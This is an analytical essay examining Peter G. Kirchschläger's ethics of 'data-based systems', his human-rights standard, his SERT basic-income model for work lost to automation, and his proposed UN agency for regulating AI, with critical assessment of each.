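# Peter G. Kirchschläger's proposal for an International Data-Based Systems Agency at the United Nations

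## Kirchschläger, his book, and the case for saying "data-based systems"

Peter G. Kirchschläger, a theological ethicist at the University of Lucerne in Switzerland, argues that people should say "data-based systems" instead of "artificial intelligence". He believes these systems must respect human rights at every stage from design to use, and that nobody should use one that does not. To enforce that standard, he wants the United Nations to set up an International Data-Based Systems Agency (IDA), modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes peaceful nuclear technology and checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

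Kirchschläger's reasons for saying "data-based systems" are also his reasons for not letting machines make moral decisions. The rest of his proposal assumes that only humans are responsible for what machines do.

Kirchschläger (Kirchschlaeger in his English publications) came to the subject from human rights. According to the author's note in his *Artificial Intelligence and the Complexity of Ethics* (2020), he studied theology and Judaism in Lucerne, Rome and Jerusalem, then philosophy, religious studies and political science in Zurich, where he took his doctorate in 2008. From 2011 to 2015 he sat on the board of the Swiss Centre of Expertise in Human Rights. Much of his work from those years deals with how to justify human rights to people who share neither a religion nor a worldview. His answer, which he calls the principle of vulnerability, starts from the fact that every person can come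 to harm and cannot know when. He argues that anyone who recognizes this about themselves and everyone else has reason to grant everyone the protection of rights.

Since 2017 Kirchschläger has held the chair of theological ethics at the University of Lucerne and directed its Institute of Social Ethics. His university profile, *Prof. Dr. theol. lic. phil. Peter G. Kirchschläger*, also lists a visiting professorship since 2023 at ETH Zurich, at the Chair for Neuronal Learning and Intelligent Systems and the ETH AI Center. This post places him among the people who build the systems he criticises. He also presides over the Swiss Federal Ethics Committee, according to Tech Policy Press's author page *Peter G. Kirchschlaeger*.

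### The book

Kirchschläger states his position most fully in *Digital Transformation and Ethics* (Nomos, 2021), a 537-page book with more than a hundred pages of references. In the prologue, he asks what a dictator would wish for in order to control as many people as possible. He answers that the dictator would want everyone to be connected to everyone else all the time, and would want to be able to reach into the network. He says a company that wants as many customers as possible would wish for the same thing.

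In chapters two to five, Kirchschläger argues that technology needs ethical guidance and that machines cannot supply it. He chooses responsibility, justice and human rights as his criteria in chapter six, and in chapter seven, which is some 140 pages long, he applies them to health care, cryptocurrencies, automated weapons, online hate speech, driverless cars, "nudging" and the loss of paid jobs. The last chapter contains his proposals on work, taxes, patents and many other subjects, including about three pages on the agency, which he then abbreviated DSA. He criticizes the practice of asking technology companies how states should regulate them, which he compares to a teacher asking pupils caught cheating how to supervise the next exam.

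Nomos published a 574-page German edition, *Digitale Transformation und Ethik*, in 2024 as the first volume of the series "Ethik | Ethics". The German subtitle puts "Künstliche Intelligenz" in quotation marks, whereas the English subtitle uses the term artificial intelligence without them.

The English edition opens with fifteen pages of endorsements, headed "Reviews", from a cardinal, several executives and many professors. There are fewer actual reviews. Anup Kumar Das's *Digital Transformation and Ethics in the Context of Responsible Artificial Intelligence* (2021), in the *Journal of Scientometric Research*, goes through the book chapter by chapter, recommends it, and faults only its lack of an index. Das does not test the argument, and two of the review's judgements (that the book is a "timely caution", and that AI is not "energy neutral") closely follow the wording of endorsements printed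 in the book. Claudia Paganini's *Peter G. Kirchschlaeger* (2022) is a three-page review in the German journal *Communicatio Socialis*. A third reviewer, Darius Meier, wrote in the magazine *Aufbruch* while a doctoral student at the institute that Kirchschläger directs, as the University of Lucerne states in its notice *"Aufbruch": High time for ethical baselines for robots & co*. The book's reception has been friendly, but it gives little evidence of whether the argument holds.

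### Why not "intelligence"

Kirchschläger has argued for the new name several times, with small changes. The two versions most relevant here are *Ethische KI?* (2022), a German article whose subtitle translates as "data-based systems with ethics", and *Securing a Future for Humanity and the Planet in Times of "AI"* (2025), in the Slovenian theological quarterly *Bogoslovni vestnik*.

Kirchschläger starts from the definition of AI as the attempt to imitate or perform cognitive functions of human thought by technical means. He counters with the philosopher Catrin Misselhorn's remark that intelligence also depends on how one solves a cognitive problem, not only on whether one solves it. He says machines imitate only part of the human range, and within that part they may come to resemble human intelligence but can never be the same as it.

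Kirchschläger's main example of what data-based systems lack is emotional and social intelligence. Engineers could train a care robot to cry when a patient cries, but nobody would conclude that the robot was sad. They could also train it to slap the crying patient, and it would do that just as well. A human nurse would have to overcome or lack something to slap a patient, while the robot has nothing of the kind to overcome. Kirchschläger thinks this difference matters ethically as well as conceptually, because he considers authenticity part of treating patients with dignity.

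Kirchschläger next turns to what he calls moral capability, the capacity to recognise ethical rules as binding and to set them for oneself. Suppose a self-driving car adopts a rule that permits running people over so that it can arrive sooner. A human driver can see that this rule is illegitimate even though it is efficient, but he argues that the car cannot. His argument draws on Kant's idea that a moral rule must be one we could want as a universal law. Kirchschläger requires "good reasons" for a rule, meaning reasons that all humans could conceivably agree to as free and equal persons. This agreement is a thought experiment rather than a vote, and he insists in the 2021 book that a democratic majority can be morally wrong.

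Even a machine with excellent rules would fall short, because ethics sometimes requires going beyond rules. Aristotle called this *epikeia*, usually translated as equity, which means correcting a law where its general wording leaves a gap. Kirchschläger extends the idea to all moral norms. A rule can reach its limit in a particular encounter with particular people, and somebody has to recognize when that happens. Principles can also conflict. He concludes that nobody can translate ethics completely into mathematics, programming or training, and that humans therefore carry exclusive responsibility for what machines do.

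Kirchschläger drops the word "intelligence" and uses "data-based systems" to describe systems that generate, collect and evaluate data, and that perceive, predict and decide on that basis. He thinks the name also indicates how they can fail. A system that relies on data may inherit the data's biases, and it may confuse correlation with causation. His example is that children eat more ice cream in a summer month and also have more car accidents, but the ice cream does not cause the accidents. In a lecture at Lucerne, *Digitalisierung und «künstliche Intelligenz»* (2024), he adds that the new term prevents people from trusting the systems too much. He offers no evidence for this empirical claim.

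### "With ethics" but not "ethical"

Kirchschläger thinks engineers can and should program or train systems to respect human dignity, observe human rights, and not lie or steal. Systems can also help people with their own moral decisions. But he rejects the word "ethical" in "ethical AI" because it credits the machine with a quality that belongs to the people who made it. A system follows good rules without knowing that they are good, and would follow bad ones in the same way. In the 2022 article he quotes Brigitte Krenn, a researcher on robot ethics: "a robot should not be ethical by itself; it should be ethically used."

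He applies the same test to related terms. He argues that "autonomous vehicles" should be called "self-driving vehicles", because autonomy in Kant's sense means giving oneself the moral law. He also criticises the term "trustworthy AI", and in the 2020 article cites the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who calls it "conceptual nonsense".

The 2020 article also contains a more practical worry, which deserves more attention than he gives it. Some moral theories are easier to put into numbers than others, so an engineer who believes that the right ethic is one of duties and rights may still end up giving a machine a consequentialist ethic, which adds up good and bad outcomes.

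### Does the new name fit?

Some of the most impressive systems do not learn from a stock of human data. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi from the rules and from games against itself. AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system from 2024, improved by attempting formal mathematical proofs and learning from those that a proof checker accepted. Kirchschläger can reply that his definition includes the generation of data, and that self-played games and a proof checker's results are data. That is fair, but the criticism he attaches to the name concerns data gathered from the human world, with its prejudices and accidental correlations. A program that learns Go only from the rules and its own games has no social prejudice to inherit. If "data-based" covers such programs too, the term is still accurate but no longer warns of any particular problem.

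The term "data-based systems" also has unclear boundaries. It could describe a payroll database, which collects and evaluates data, a weather model, which predicts from data, or a thermostat, which senses the temperature and acts on it. The 2022 article mentions only the generation, collection and processing of large quantities of data, which any big retailer's customer database does. The fuller 2025 list, which includes perception, prediction and decision, is better but still covers a spreadsheet that turns income figures into credit decisions. The term also fits poorly with the "knowledge-based systems" of earlier decades, which were generally called AI although their makers wrote the rules by hand. Kirchschläger says only that his term does not stop anyone from learning from that research.

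"Artificial intelligence" also has unclear boundaries, as Kirchschläger points out, but legislators who kept the term have had to add a criterion. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system counts as AI only if it *infers* from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which separates it from ordinary software. Kirchschläger's definition has no equivalent criterion, and an agency that had to approve products before sale would need one.

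Kirchschläger's case against the term "artificial intelligence" has a further difficulty. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, which gave the field its name and which he quotes, conjectured only that a machine could be made to *simulate* every feature of intelligence, and he grants simulation. Ordinary usage doesn't make warmth or conscience a condition of intelligence either, since a brilliant and callous mathematician is still intelligent. Kirchschläger is recommending a richer concept that takes in the whole person. There may be good reasons to want it, but people who say "artificial intelligence" in the thinner sense are not making a mistake about the machines.

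### "Dumber and dumber"

In the 2025 article, Kirchschläger writes that so-called AI is getting "dumber and dumber" because it learns from data that increasingly includes its own output. This claim has aged badly, though the worry had some basis. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models reflect the original data less and less accurately, starting with its rarer parts. But developers can mix in human data and filter model output, and in mathematics a checker can reject every faulty proof.

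Results in mathematics contradict the idea that these systems get dumber. In July 2024 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaProof and a companion system had solved four of the six problems at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, enough for a silver medal. A year later the company reported that a version of its Gemini model had solved five of the six new problems, enough for gold.

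Several of Kirchschläger's premises depend on how well the systems perform. One is the claim, made in the 2020 article and again in the 2021 book, that the systems work without a theory and accept a solution while neglecting the search for reasons. A formal proof consists entirely of checked reasons, so a system that produces one has not neglected them. Another is the claim that conflicts between principles overtax the systems. When Kirchschläger first made it, it was natural to picture a programmer writing moral rules into code. Language models instead learn from vast numbers of worked examples and can discuss the details of an unusual case, so whether they handle such cases well now has to be tested.

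Other premises of his argument do not depend on how well machines perform. Three pages after "dumber and dumber" he lists the areas where they already far outperform humans: handling and storing large amounts of data, computing power, and logical deduction. He can count the olympiad proofs as logical deduction, although finding such a proof also means choosing which of countless routes to try, and many would call that intelligence if anything is. Better engineering would not refute his point about emotion either. According to Kathpress's report *Ethiker Kirchschläger* (2026), he said in November 2026 that a robot can simulate emotions so well that he no longer notices it is a machine, but for him this is still simulation. The same month he was promoting a new book, *Ethik der "KI"*. According to Lena Heinzer's radio feature *ethisch vs. künstlich* (2026), he rejects the word "intelligent"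 for two reasons: machines lack emotions, and they lack moral capability.

A current chatbot can explain, in good Kantian terms, why nobody could will a rule that lets cars run people over to save time. Kirchschläger would presumably answer that the chatbot produces the reasons without recognising them as binding. He may be right, but if no output could ever count as recognition, his claim that machines lack it rests entirely on his account of what machines are, so that account has to be strong.

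### Can a machine be a moral agent?

In the 2020 article he gives four reasons why it cannot be: machines lack conscience, freedom, responsibility and autonomy. The 2025 article adds vulnerability. Two of these reasons, responsibility and autonomy, depend on freedom. He says in 2020 that machines cannot bear responsibility because they lack freedom, and in 2022 that without freedom they cannot have autonomy either. He argues that machines are not free because humans design and build them, and even a self-learning machine goes back, figuratively speaking, to a first line of code that a human wrote.

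This seems to me​ the weakest link.

No one chooses their genes, mother tongue or upbringing. Philosophers who think freedom is compatible with causal determination ask whether an agent can respond to reasons, not who set it in motion. Engineers write the training procedure for a modern neural network, but the billions of numbers that determine what it does are produced by training. Kirchschläger's argument from vulnerability is stronger. A machine that cannot suffer has nothing of its own at stake when it harms someone, however far removed it is from its first line of code.

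Defenders of functional moral agency, whom he names in 2020, would say that he addresses a different question from theirs. Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004 to count a system as a moral agent if it interacts with its surroundings, changes its own states and rules, and can cause moral good or evil. Their definition does not require free will or an inner life. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen, in their 2009 book *Moral Machines*, described a "functional morality" between the mere tool and the full moral agent. They argued that machines already act in situations no designer foresaw, so engineers should make them sensitive to moral considerations, whatever philosophers call the result.

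Kirchschläger accepts that systems can follow moral rules, make decisions by them and act accordingly, but he fears that talk of moral machines will let people pass the blame to a device. Floridi and Sanders, however, hold that people can identify a machine as the source of a harm, and modify it or switch it off, while full responsibility stays with humans. One can therefore think Kirchschläger wrong about machine freedom and still agree with his conclusion that the manufacturer should answer for the car.

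A harder problem is that even if machines cannot be responsible, it doesn't follow that some human is. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines open a "responsibility gap", because it is unfair to blame anyone for behaviour that nobody could predict or control. Kirchschläger himself complains that these systems are unpredictable and inexplicable, which strengthens Matthias's argument. Kirchschläger's best reply is what he calls design responsibility. Data-based systems "do not simply fall from the sky", he writes in 2025; people decide whether to build them, how, and whether to leave them unused. Someone who releases a system knowing that its behaviour is unpredictable has made a choice, and can be held responsible for that choice even if not for everything the system then does. But this reply depends on the decision to release the system, and on the standard people ought to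 use in making it.

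## Human rights as the standard, and what it means for work

Kirchschläger wants people to use human rights as the standard when they decide whether to build or release a data-based system. In his Lucerne lecture, he says the standard should be one that people around the world already accept, and that it should be minimal because a more demanding one would stifle technical progress. Human rights entitle everyone to physical survival and a life in dignity, and protect people's freedom to disagree about religion, tradition and the good life.

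Human rights are accepted in law almost worldwide. More than 170 states have joined each of the two UN covenants that turned the Universal Declaration of 1948 into binding treaties. But the United States has never ratified the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights. These exceptions matter because companies from the two countries build most of the leading data-based systems.

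### The principle of vulnerability

States can accept a standard without having good reasons for it, so Kirchschläger also needs his principle of vulnerability to justify human rights. He developed it in his 2013 book *Wie können Menschenrechte begründet werden?* ("How can human rights be justified?"). He argues that people who notice they can be hurt also notice that they live their lives from a first-person perspective, and that an injury could damage or end their ability to do so. It is then prudent for them to claim protection for themselves and, because everyone is vulnerable in this way, to grant it to everyone else.

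This appeal to prudence is the weak point, because it works best between people of similar strength. Thomas Hobbes, who also argued from prudence, needed the premise that even the weakest person can kill the strongest. A dictator can usually expect other people to be the ones who get hurt. Kirchschläger can answer that dictators fall and that everyone gets old, but a powerful person may still prefer to buy protection for himself. The Kantian test that Kirchschläger applies to moral rules would serve him better here. Under that test, a rule must be one that everyone could accept as free and equal persons, whatever their own chances of being harmed.

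He adds that human rights help innovation, because they protect free thought, free speech and access to information, and because self-determination produces a diversity of people and ideas. The argument has some merit, though the Soviet Union launched the first satellite without free speech. It also covers only some rights, since protecting privacy, the right he defends in most detail, deprives developers of data they would like to have.

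### From the mine to the decision not to use

Under the standard that Kirchschläger calls human rights-based data-based systems (HRBDS), people must respect, protect and realise human rights at every stage. In the lecture, the stages start with the mining of raw materials, so a device would fail the standard if children had dug the cobalt in its battery. Design and development come next, and Kirchschläger told companies in *Steps Towards “Responsible” and Human-Centered “AI”* (2026) that ethics should be part of them from the beginning. Production, distribution and use follow.

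Kirchschläger gives the most detail on data, for which he proposes a principle he calls purpose-bound data use. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car has to say who she is, where she is and where she wants to go. Without her informed consent, the operator may use this information only to drive her there. With it, the operator may also keep fully anonymised data to improve the service. She may not sell her data, even for a cheaper ride, because he regards privacy as inalienable. This ban on selling is much stricter than ordinary consumer protection, and it would end any service that people get in exchange for their data.

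The final stage is the decision not to use a system at all. Automated weapons are his clearest case. He argues that they cannot tell combatants from civilians, and that they make war more likely because a government that expects fewer casualties risks less political damage. The first argument may weaken as the machines improve, but the second would apply even to a weapon that never mistook a civilian for a soldier.

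All this is hard to reconcile with the idea of a minimum standard. The list of rights may be short, but Kirchschläger applies it to the whole supply chain and, as the next rule shows, allows no exceptions. Read literally, HRBDS would rule out a cancer-detection program because of rights violations at a mine its developers didn't know about. A workable version would have to specify how far down the chain a developer must look and how long it has to correct violations.

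### No benefit offsets a violation

According to Kirchschläger, people who discuss the ethics of data-based systems keep making two mistakes. They weigh a system's dangers against its opportunities, as if one could offset the other, and they tolerate violations when they expect a large benefit. He replies that "every single violation of human rights proves to be ethically unacceptable". This rule is appealing because a company should not be able to defend an app that harms some children by pointing to the millions who enjoy it. Robert Nozick and Ronald Dworkin, who disagreed about much else, both held that rights rule out this kind of trade-off.

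Human rights are harder to apply as a standard when they conflict. For example, a hospital might want to train a system to recognise a rare cancer. (Kirchschläger lists better tumour classification among the benefits of data-based systems.) If the country has only forty cases, removing the names will not hide who the patients are. Some of the patients have died and cannot be asked for consent, and others refuse it. If most of the refusals come from one ethnic group, the system may work worse for that group.

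Kirchschläger comes closest to addressing such a case when he draws a comparison with a doctor. A doctor uses what patients tell her in order to treat them, may not sell it, and may pass on fully anonymised data for research with their informed consent. This is stricter than the EU's data protection law, which does not cover truly anonymous data. The comparison settles the ordinary case, and under it the hospital with forty patients would have to stop. But the covenant on economic, social and cultural rights also recognises a right to the highest attainable standard of health, so people whose cancer goes undetected may have a claim of their own. The no-offset rule does not determine which claim should prevail. Where principles conflict, Kirchschläger relies on human judgement in the concrete situation. That may suit a doctor, but a regulator has to treat like cases alike and tell developers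 in advance what it will allow.

Human-rights lawyers usually handle such conflicts by distinguishing between limiting a right and violating it. The European Convention on Human Rights lets a state limit privacy to protect health if the limit has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. Judges ask whether the measure serves its aim, whether a less intrusive one would work, and whether the gain justifies the intrusion. The legal philosopher Robert Alexy defends this proportionality test by arguing that most rights are principles, which a state must realise as far as circumstances and competing principles allow. Stavros Tsakyrakis objected in 2009 that such balancing treats rights as just another interest to be weighed. A few rights, such as freedom from torture, cannot be limited.

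Kirchschläger could distinguish violations from proportionate limitations and still hold that no benefit justifies a violation. But expected benefits would then help determine what counts as a violation, so his rule would prohibit much less than it appears to. The choice matters for policies such as the European Health Data Space, an EU regulation in force since March 2025. It will let approved researchers use patient records without asking each patient first, though patients can opt out. This looks like an EU-wide violation by his consent standard, but it might well pass a proportionality test.

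### Three questions for existing rules

Kirchschläger judges any set of rules by whether anyone can use it to stop a state or a company from violating human rights, whether it forces multinational technology companies to change what they do, and whether anyone can use it to hold violators to account. He says that voluntary principles, which he calls "the sermons", and national and regional laws, which he calls "the locals", both fail all three tests.

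Kirchschläger is mostly right about voluntary principles. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that breaks international norms, and nobody could hold the company to it. His other example, Meta, is less clear-cut than he suggests. In January 2025 the company ended fact-checking in the United States and loosened its rules on hate speech, but it did not stop moderating content.

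His answer is wrong for the European Union. In the 2025 article he describes the AI Act as a political agreement, although it became law in August 2024. Since February 2025 it has banned, among other things, social scoring, most systems that infer employees' emotions, and the untargeted scraping of faces from the internet to build recognition databases. A company that breaks a ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to add a ban on systems that make sexual images of children, or of adults without their consent. This ban would cover something close to Kirchschläger's recurring example, an app that sexualises pictures of children. The same deal postponed most duties for high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants, from August 2026 to December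 2027 or later.

Older laws had already produced some results. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT went offline there for about a month, until the company added an age check and a way for people to object to their data being used for training. So the answer to at least his first two questions is yes.

The law is harder to enforce against states. The AI Act does not apply to military or national-security uses, and each member state decides whether its own authorities can be fined. In 2023, the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Glukhin v. Russia* that Moscow police had violated a peaceful protester's rights by using facial recognition to find him, but Russia had already left the European Convention on Human Rights. Foreign companies can also avoid enforcement. Several European authorities have fined Clearview AI,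 an American firm that built a search engine for faces, but the firm maintains that European law does not apply to it.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which Kirchschläger mentions without examining, fits his pessimism better. States outside Europe can join this treaty on human rights and AI, but it leaves out national defence, lets states exempt national security, and allows each state to choose how it will deal with private companies. It creates no court or fines, only a conference where the parties report to one another. So fairer answers would be "yes" for some violations by companies in one region, and "rarely" for states. This still leaves a case for something global, though a weaker one than three answers of "no" suggest.

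### Fewer jobs, or different ones?

Kirchschläger has developed his standard furthest on the subject of work. Kirchschlaeger (2025), in *Ethics and the Digital Transformation of Human Work*, lists thirty differences between this wave of automation and earlier ones, to answer the objection that new technology has always created more jobs than it destroyed. The most important are that companies now use machines to replace people rather than to make their work easier, and that the change affects surgeons and lawyers as well as people without qualifications. He illustrates the first in a short newsletter article, *1. Mai* (2022), by contrasting the tractor, which made the farmer's work easier, with the self-checkout, which replaces the cashier.

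The tractor is a poor example for Kirchschläger. About 40 per cent of American workers had jobs in farming in 1900 and about 2 per cent in 2000, and machines were a large part of the reason. Those workers, or their children, found jobs in factories and offices. The main question is whether displaced workers will again have other work to move to, so his point about surgeons and lawyers matters more here than his point about motives. If machines can learn the new jobs as fast as people can, the shift out of farming gives little reason to expect that they will.

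Kirchschläger's figures don't settle how much paid work will disappear. In an interview in the magazine feature *99 %* (Kromp and Gulnerits, 2025), he cites unnamed studies, some predicting that 50 per cent of paid tasks will disappear and others 70 to 80 per cent, and expects fundamental change in about five years. Two months later, according to the University of Lucerne's *Between 50 and 70 percent of today's schoolchildren* (2025), he predicted that 50 to 70 per cent of today's schoolchildren would not have a job. These claims differ because a job consists of many tasks, and a machine can take over half of them while the person stays employed to do the rest. In his January 2026 essay *What happens when paid work disappears?*, he goes further and writes that "emerging evidence" shows whole professions vanishing faster than new ones appear.

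Labour-market research from 2025 does not show that. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 25,000 Danish workers in occupations exposed to chatbots and found no effect on pay or hours larger than about 1 per cent. But Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in American payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations, such as software development, had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones. The World Economic Forum, whose forecast Kromp and Gulnerits report next to the interview, expects 92 million jobs to disappear and 170 million to appear by 2030, based largely on employers' stated plans.

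A research note for the Austrian Parliament concludes that the evidence is too unclear to extrapolate from, and that studies of what machines could do in principle underestimate how hard it is to use them in practice. Some firms have had to rehire people. Hallo Wochenende reports that Clemens Fuest, head of the ifo Institute in Munich, sees "considerable uncertainty" even about whether demand for labour will rise or fall. In *Künstliche Intelligenz und menschliche Sorgen*, written for the Swiss business federation economiesuisse, Keberle (2025) calls the fear of job losses pure projection while unemployment is low. That dismissal is premature, because low unemployment in 2025 is weak evidence about 2030, and the 2025 studies measured the effects of much weaker systems than those now on sale. Kirchschläger may turn out to be right about the direction, but he presents a forecast as if it were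 an established finding.

### Society-time and a conditional income

Kirchschläger worries that a decline in paid work would mean losing wages, the taxes that pay for public services, and the forty functions he attributes to a job, including daily structure, identity and a sense of purpose. He does not think less paid work is bad in itself. He calls it irresponsible to tell people to retrain for jobs that may not exist, because this makes individuals carry the burden of a change in the whole economy.

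His remedy is the Society-, Entrepreneurship-, Research-Time Model (SERT). Everyone would receive a basic income high enough for a life in dignity, not only for survival. In return, everyone would owe the same amount of *society-time*, which is work for the common good chosen from a wide range of options, such as caring for old people. *Research-time* covers education and science, and *entrepreneurship-time* covers innovation and starting or running a business. People who commit to either would owe less society-time or none. Taxes on capital, data and the use of data-based systems would fund the model, in place of taxes on work.

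SERT differs from an unconditional basic income because it requires service. Kirchschläger objects that an unconditional income gives people money but not the other things a job gave them. A critic could reply that people with a secure income can find these for themselves, and he partly agrees, since he told Kromp that he trusts people to do something sensible with their time. His best argument for an obligation is that work teaches us to get along with people we did not choose, which few of us would volunteer to do.

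The economists Korinek and Megan Juelfs argue for the opposite policy in *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work* (2022). They accept that governments may have reason to encourage work because it can bring social connections and political stability, but they expect that in the long run society would do better to provide these benefits in other ways. They calculate that, as income from machines grows and labour loses value, it is best to release people from work gradually, beginning with those who produce little and dislike their jobs. Kirchschläger would keep these people in service and excuse entrepreneurs instead.

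The exemptions look unfair in other ways. Kromp asked whether a brothel operator would be exempt as an entrepreneur. Kirchschläger conceded that opinions would differ about the business's social value, but said he would define entrepreneurship very broadly. Yet his list of exemptions does not include a nurse in an ordinary paid job.

SERT also has to pass Kirchschläger's own human-rights test. The treaties forbid forced labour, with exceptions for military or civilian service and for normal civic duties. Cutting off someone who refuses society-time may be force, depending on whether that person has another way to live, and SERT is a plan for a world in which many people have none. If people need an income to live in dignity, it is hard to see how he could let anyone lose it. Privacy is a smaller problem. He wants a digital system to record each person's service, possibly using a blockchain,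 which would make the records hard to delete.

He cites the Swiss civilian service as proof that the idea works, but that service is an alternative to the army, takes in a few thousand people a year and ends after a fixed number of days. Swiss voters have also rejected both halves of SERT separately. In 2016, 77 per cent voted against an unconditional basic income, and in November 2025, 84 per cent voted against compulsory civic service for everyone. Christine Lagarde, the president of the European Central Bank, calls SERT "a thought-provoking framework" in an endorsement that Kirchschläger (2026) put on a slide in *Was wäre wenn uns ´KI´ unsere Jobs raubt?*, but she doesn't say that she would adopt it.

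Paying for it would be the hardest part. The Swiss government estimated that the sum campaigners suggested in 2016, 2,500 francs a month for each adult, would have a gross cost of about 208 billion francs a year, roughly a third of the country's economic output. Kirchschläger expects automation to produce the extra wealth, and he sees the global minimum tax on multinational companies as a first step towards sharing it. But in January 2026, the countries behind that tax agreed to exempt groups with American parent companies from its main rules, and those groups include most of the firms he has in mind.

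Even an effective tax might not reach the people he worries about most. He counts the growing "digital divide" among the main dangers of data-based systems, since some regions have large data centres and others have no internet. He would introduce SERT step by step, starting where paid work shrinks fastest. Suppose a call centre in Manila closes because a company in California sells a program that answers the phone. The Philippines loses the wages, while the profits are made, and mostly taxed, elsewhere. Harmonising tax rates would not change that unless governments also agreed to send some of the revenue abroad.

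## How the agency would work

Kirchschläger's agency would act before a product reaches the market as well as after it has done harm. In the 2025 article, he gives it three functions. It would decide which data-based systems companies may sell, much as drug regulators do for medicines. It would monitor the systems in use and stop people from violating human rights with them. It would also help countries cooperate on the technology, so that its benefits come sooner. He expects market approval to work partly as a deterrent, because companies won't design a product they know they can't sell.

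Kirchschlaeger (2024), in *An International Data-Based Systems Agency IDA*, lists the agency's principles, powers and governing bodies, and comments on each principle. He published almost the same design that year, without the comments, as an appendix to a short article in the journal *Data & Policy*, under the heading *The 30 IDA-Principles*.

### The thirty principles

The first two principles require data-based systems to serve human rights and the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. Eight more concern how well people can understand a system. It must be transparent, traceable, explainable, intelligible, auditable, predictable and "decidable", and people must be able to tell causes from correlations in it. Kirchschläger separates "explainable" from "intelligible" because an explanation is of little use to people who can't understand it well enough to act on it.

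Kirchschläger takes predictability to mean *full* predictability, even for systems that learn by themselves, and asks who would board an aircraft without knowing that it could normally fly. But passengers know only that aircraft are reliable, not that they are fully predictable. No engineer can predict every answer a large language model will give, so his requirement, applied strictly, would ban all such models. A better rule might follow the one used in aviation, where authorities set a maximum probability for catastrophic failures and make manufacturers show that their aircraft stay below it.

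Systems must also adapt to people, respect their autonomy and not manipulate them. Each needs an "emergency button" and an "ethics black box", so that people can stop it and review its decisions afterwards. National regulators must approve both products and research projects. Everyone who designs, makes, sells or uses a system must be accountable and know some applied ethics. Read literally, this would include casual users, though Kirchschläger's comment on the principle mentions only professionals. Only humans may change the principles, and only in ways that serve human rights and the development goals.

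Seven of the thirty are outright bans, on:

- lethal automated weapons;
- surveillance that violates human rights;
- social scoring, whether by a state or by anyone else;
- systems that manipulate and undermine democracy;
- systems that support totalitarian systems and dictatorships;
- "super-data-based systems", or the "singularity";
- systems that "blaze the trail" for these.

The ban on supporting dictatorships would be hard to apply. Even a hospital's scheduling software arguably helps a dictator stay in power by keeping people content. Someone would also have to decide which governments are dictatorships, and several dictatorships vote in the General Assembly, which would elect the agency's leaders.

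The last two bans could matter most, but Kirchschläger does not define "super-data-based systems". He describes them only as an existential threat to humanity and the ecosystem, and says that progress towards them must stop while humans are still in control. Researchers need to know which work is forbidden, but almost any improvement to a general-purpose model might lead to something more powerful. For a similar purpose, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. This threshold is crude, but developers can calculate in advance whether a model will exceed it.

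### Members and governing bodies

States and companies would both join by ratifying the agency's statute. Kirchschläger wants companies as members because of their economic power and the responsibility that comes with it. The agency would have eight bodies:

| Body | Task | Who chooses it |
|---|---|---|
| Director General | Runs the agency | The UN General Assembly elects |
| Board | Sets the strategy | The General Assembly elects |
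| Secretariat | Carries out the work | The Director General elects, the Board confirms |
| Tripartite Council of states, companies and civil society | Advises the Director General and the Board | The General Assembly confirms |
| UN Council of the UN Secretariat and UN agencies | Works with the Director General and the Board | Seats come with the office |
| Enforcement Committees of independent experts | Check compliance and decide on sanctions | The General Assembly elects |
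| Advisory Groups of independent experts | Advise states and companies | The General Assembly elects |
| Inspectors | Visit members | The Director General and the relevant Enforcement Committee appoint |

Each state has one vote in the General Assembly, so the United States and China might have no seat on the Board. The founders of the IAEA avoided this problem in its Statute, which requires the outgoing Board of Governors to give ten seats on the next board to the members most advanced in nuclear technology. Companies would be in an even weaker position, because they would be members and owe reports and fines but have no vote in the assembly that elects the leadership. Kirchschläger names no court or other body they could appeal to, whereas disputes about the IAEA Statute can go to the International Court of Justice.

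Kirchschläger says the agency's legal basis should be a UN resolution, and members would also have to ratify a statute. The two steps can be combined, as in 1966, when the General Assembly adopted the texts of the two human-rights covenants by resolution and then opened them for states to ratify. If he has this procedure in mind, the agency would bind only the states that join. He doesn't say how many must join before it can start. The IAEA Statute needed eighteen ratifications, including at least three from among the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.

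New binding rules would normally go through the UN treaty process, but in an emergency concerning human rights, peace or sustainability, the agency could apparently make them itself. Kirchschläger doesn't say who would declare the emergency. Today only the Security Council can impose new obligations on all states without their consent, and each of its five permanent members can veto them. The permanent members are unlikely to give that power to a new agency.

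### One app, from application to fine

The app that Kirchschläger describes as sexualising pictures of children is Lensa, a Prisma Labs program that turned selfies into artistic portraits. In December 2022 Olivia Snow reported in *Wired* that Lensa had made nude images from her childhood photographs.

Under his design, Prisma Labs would have had to send the agency a digital application before it began its research. A computer program would have compared the project with the thirty principles and the law, and a human would have made the final decision. The agency would reject an app whose stated purpose was to sexualise children, but Prisma Labs would have described a program that makes flattering portraits of adults, and would probably have passed.

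Kirchschläger is confident about the screening program, arguing that if data-based systems can recognise malignant tumour cells, they must also be able to recognise racist or sexist apps. But people disagree about which apps are sexist, whereas a pathologist can confirm that a cell is malignant. Lensa's fault also appeared only when someone gave it a particular kind of picture.

The next step, market approval, offers a better chance of finding such a fault. Testers could have uploaded a child's photographs to see what happened. But Kirchschläger doesn't say which tests a product must pass, and the child's protection depends on this part of the process.

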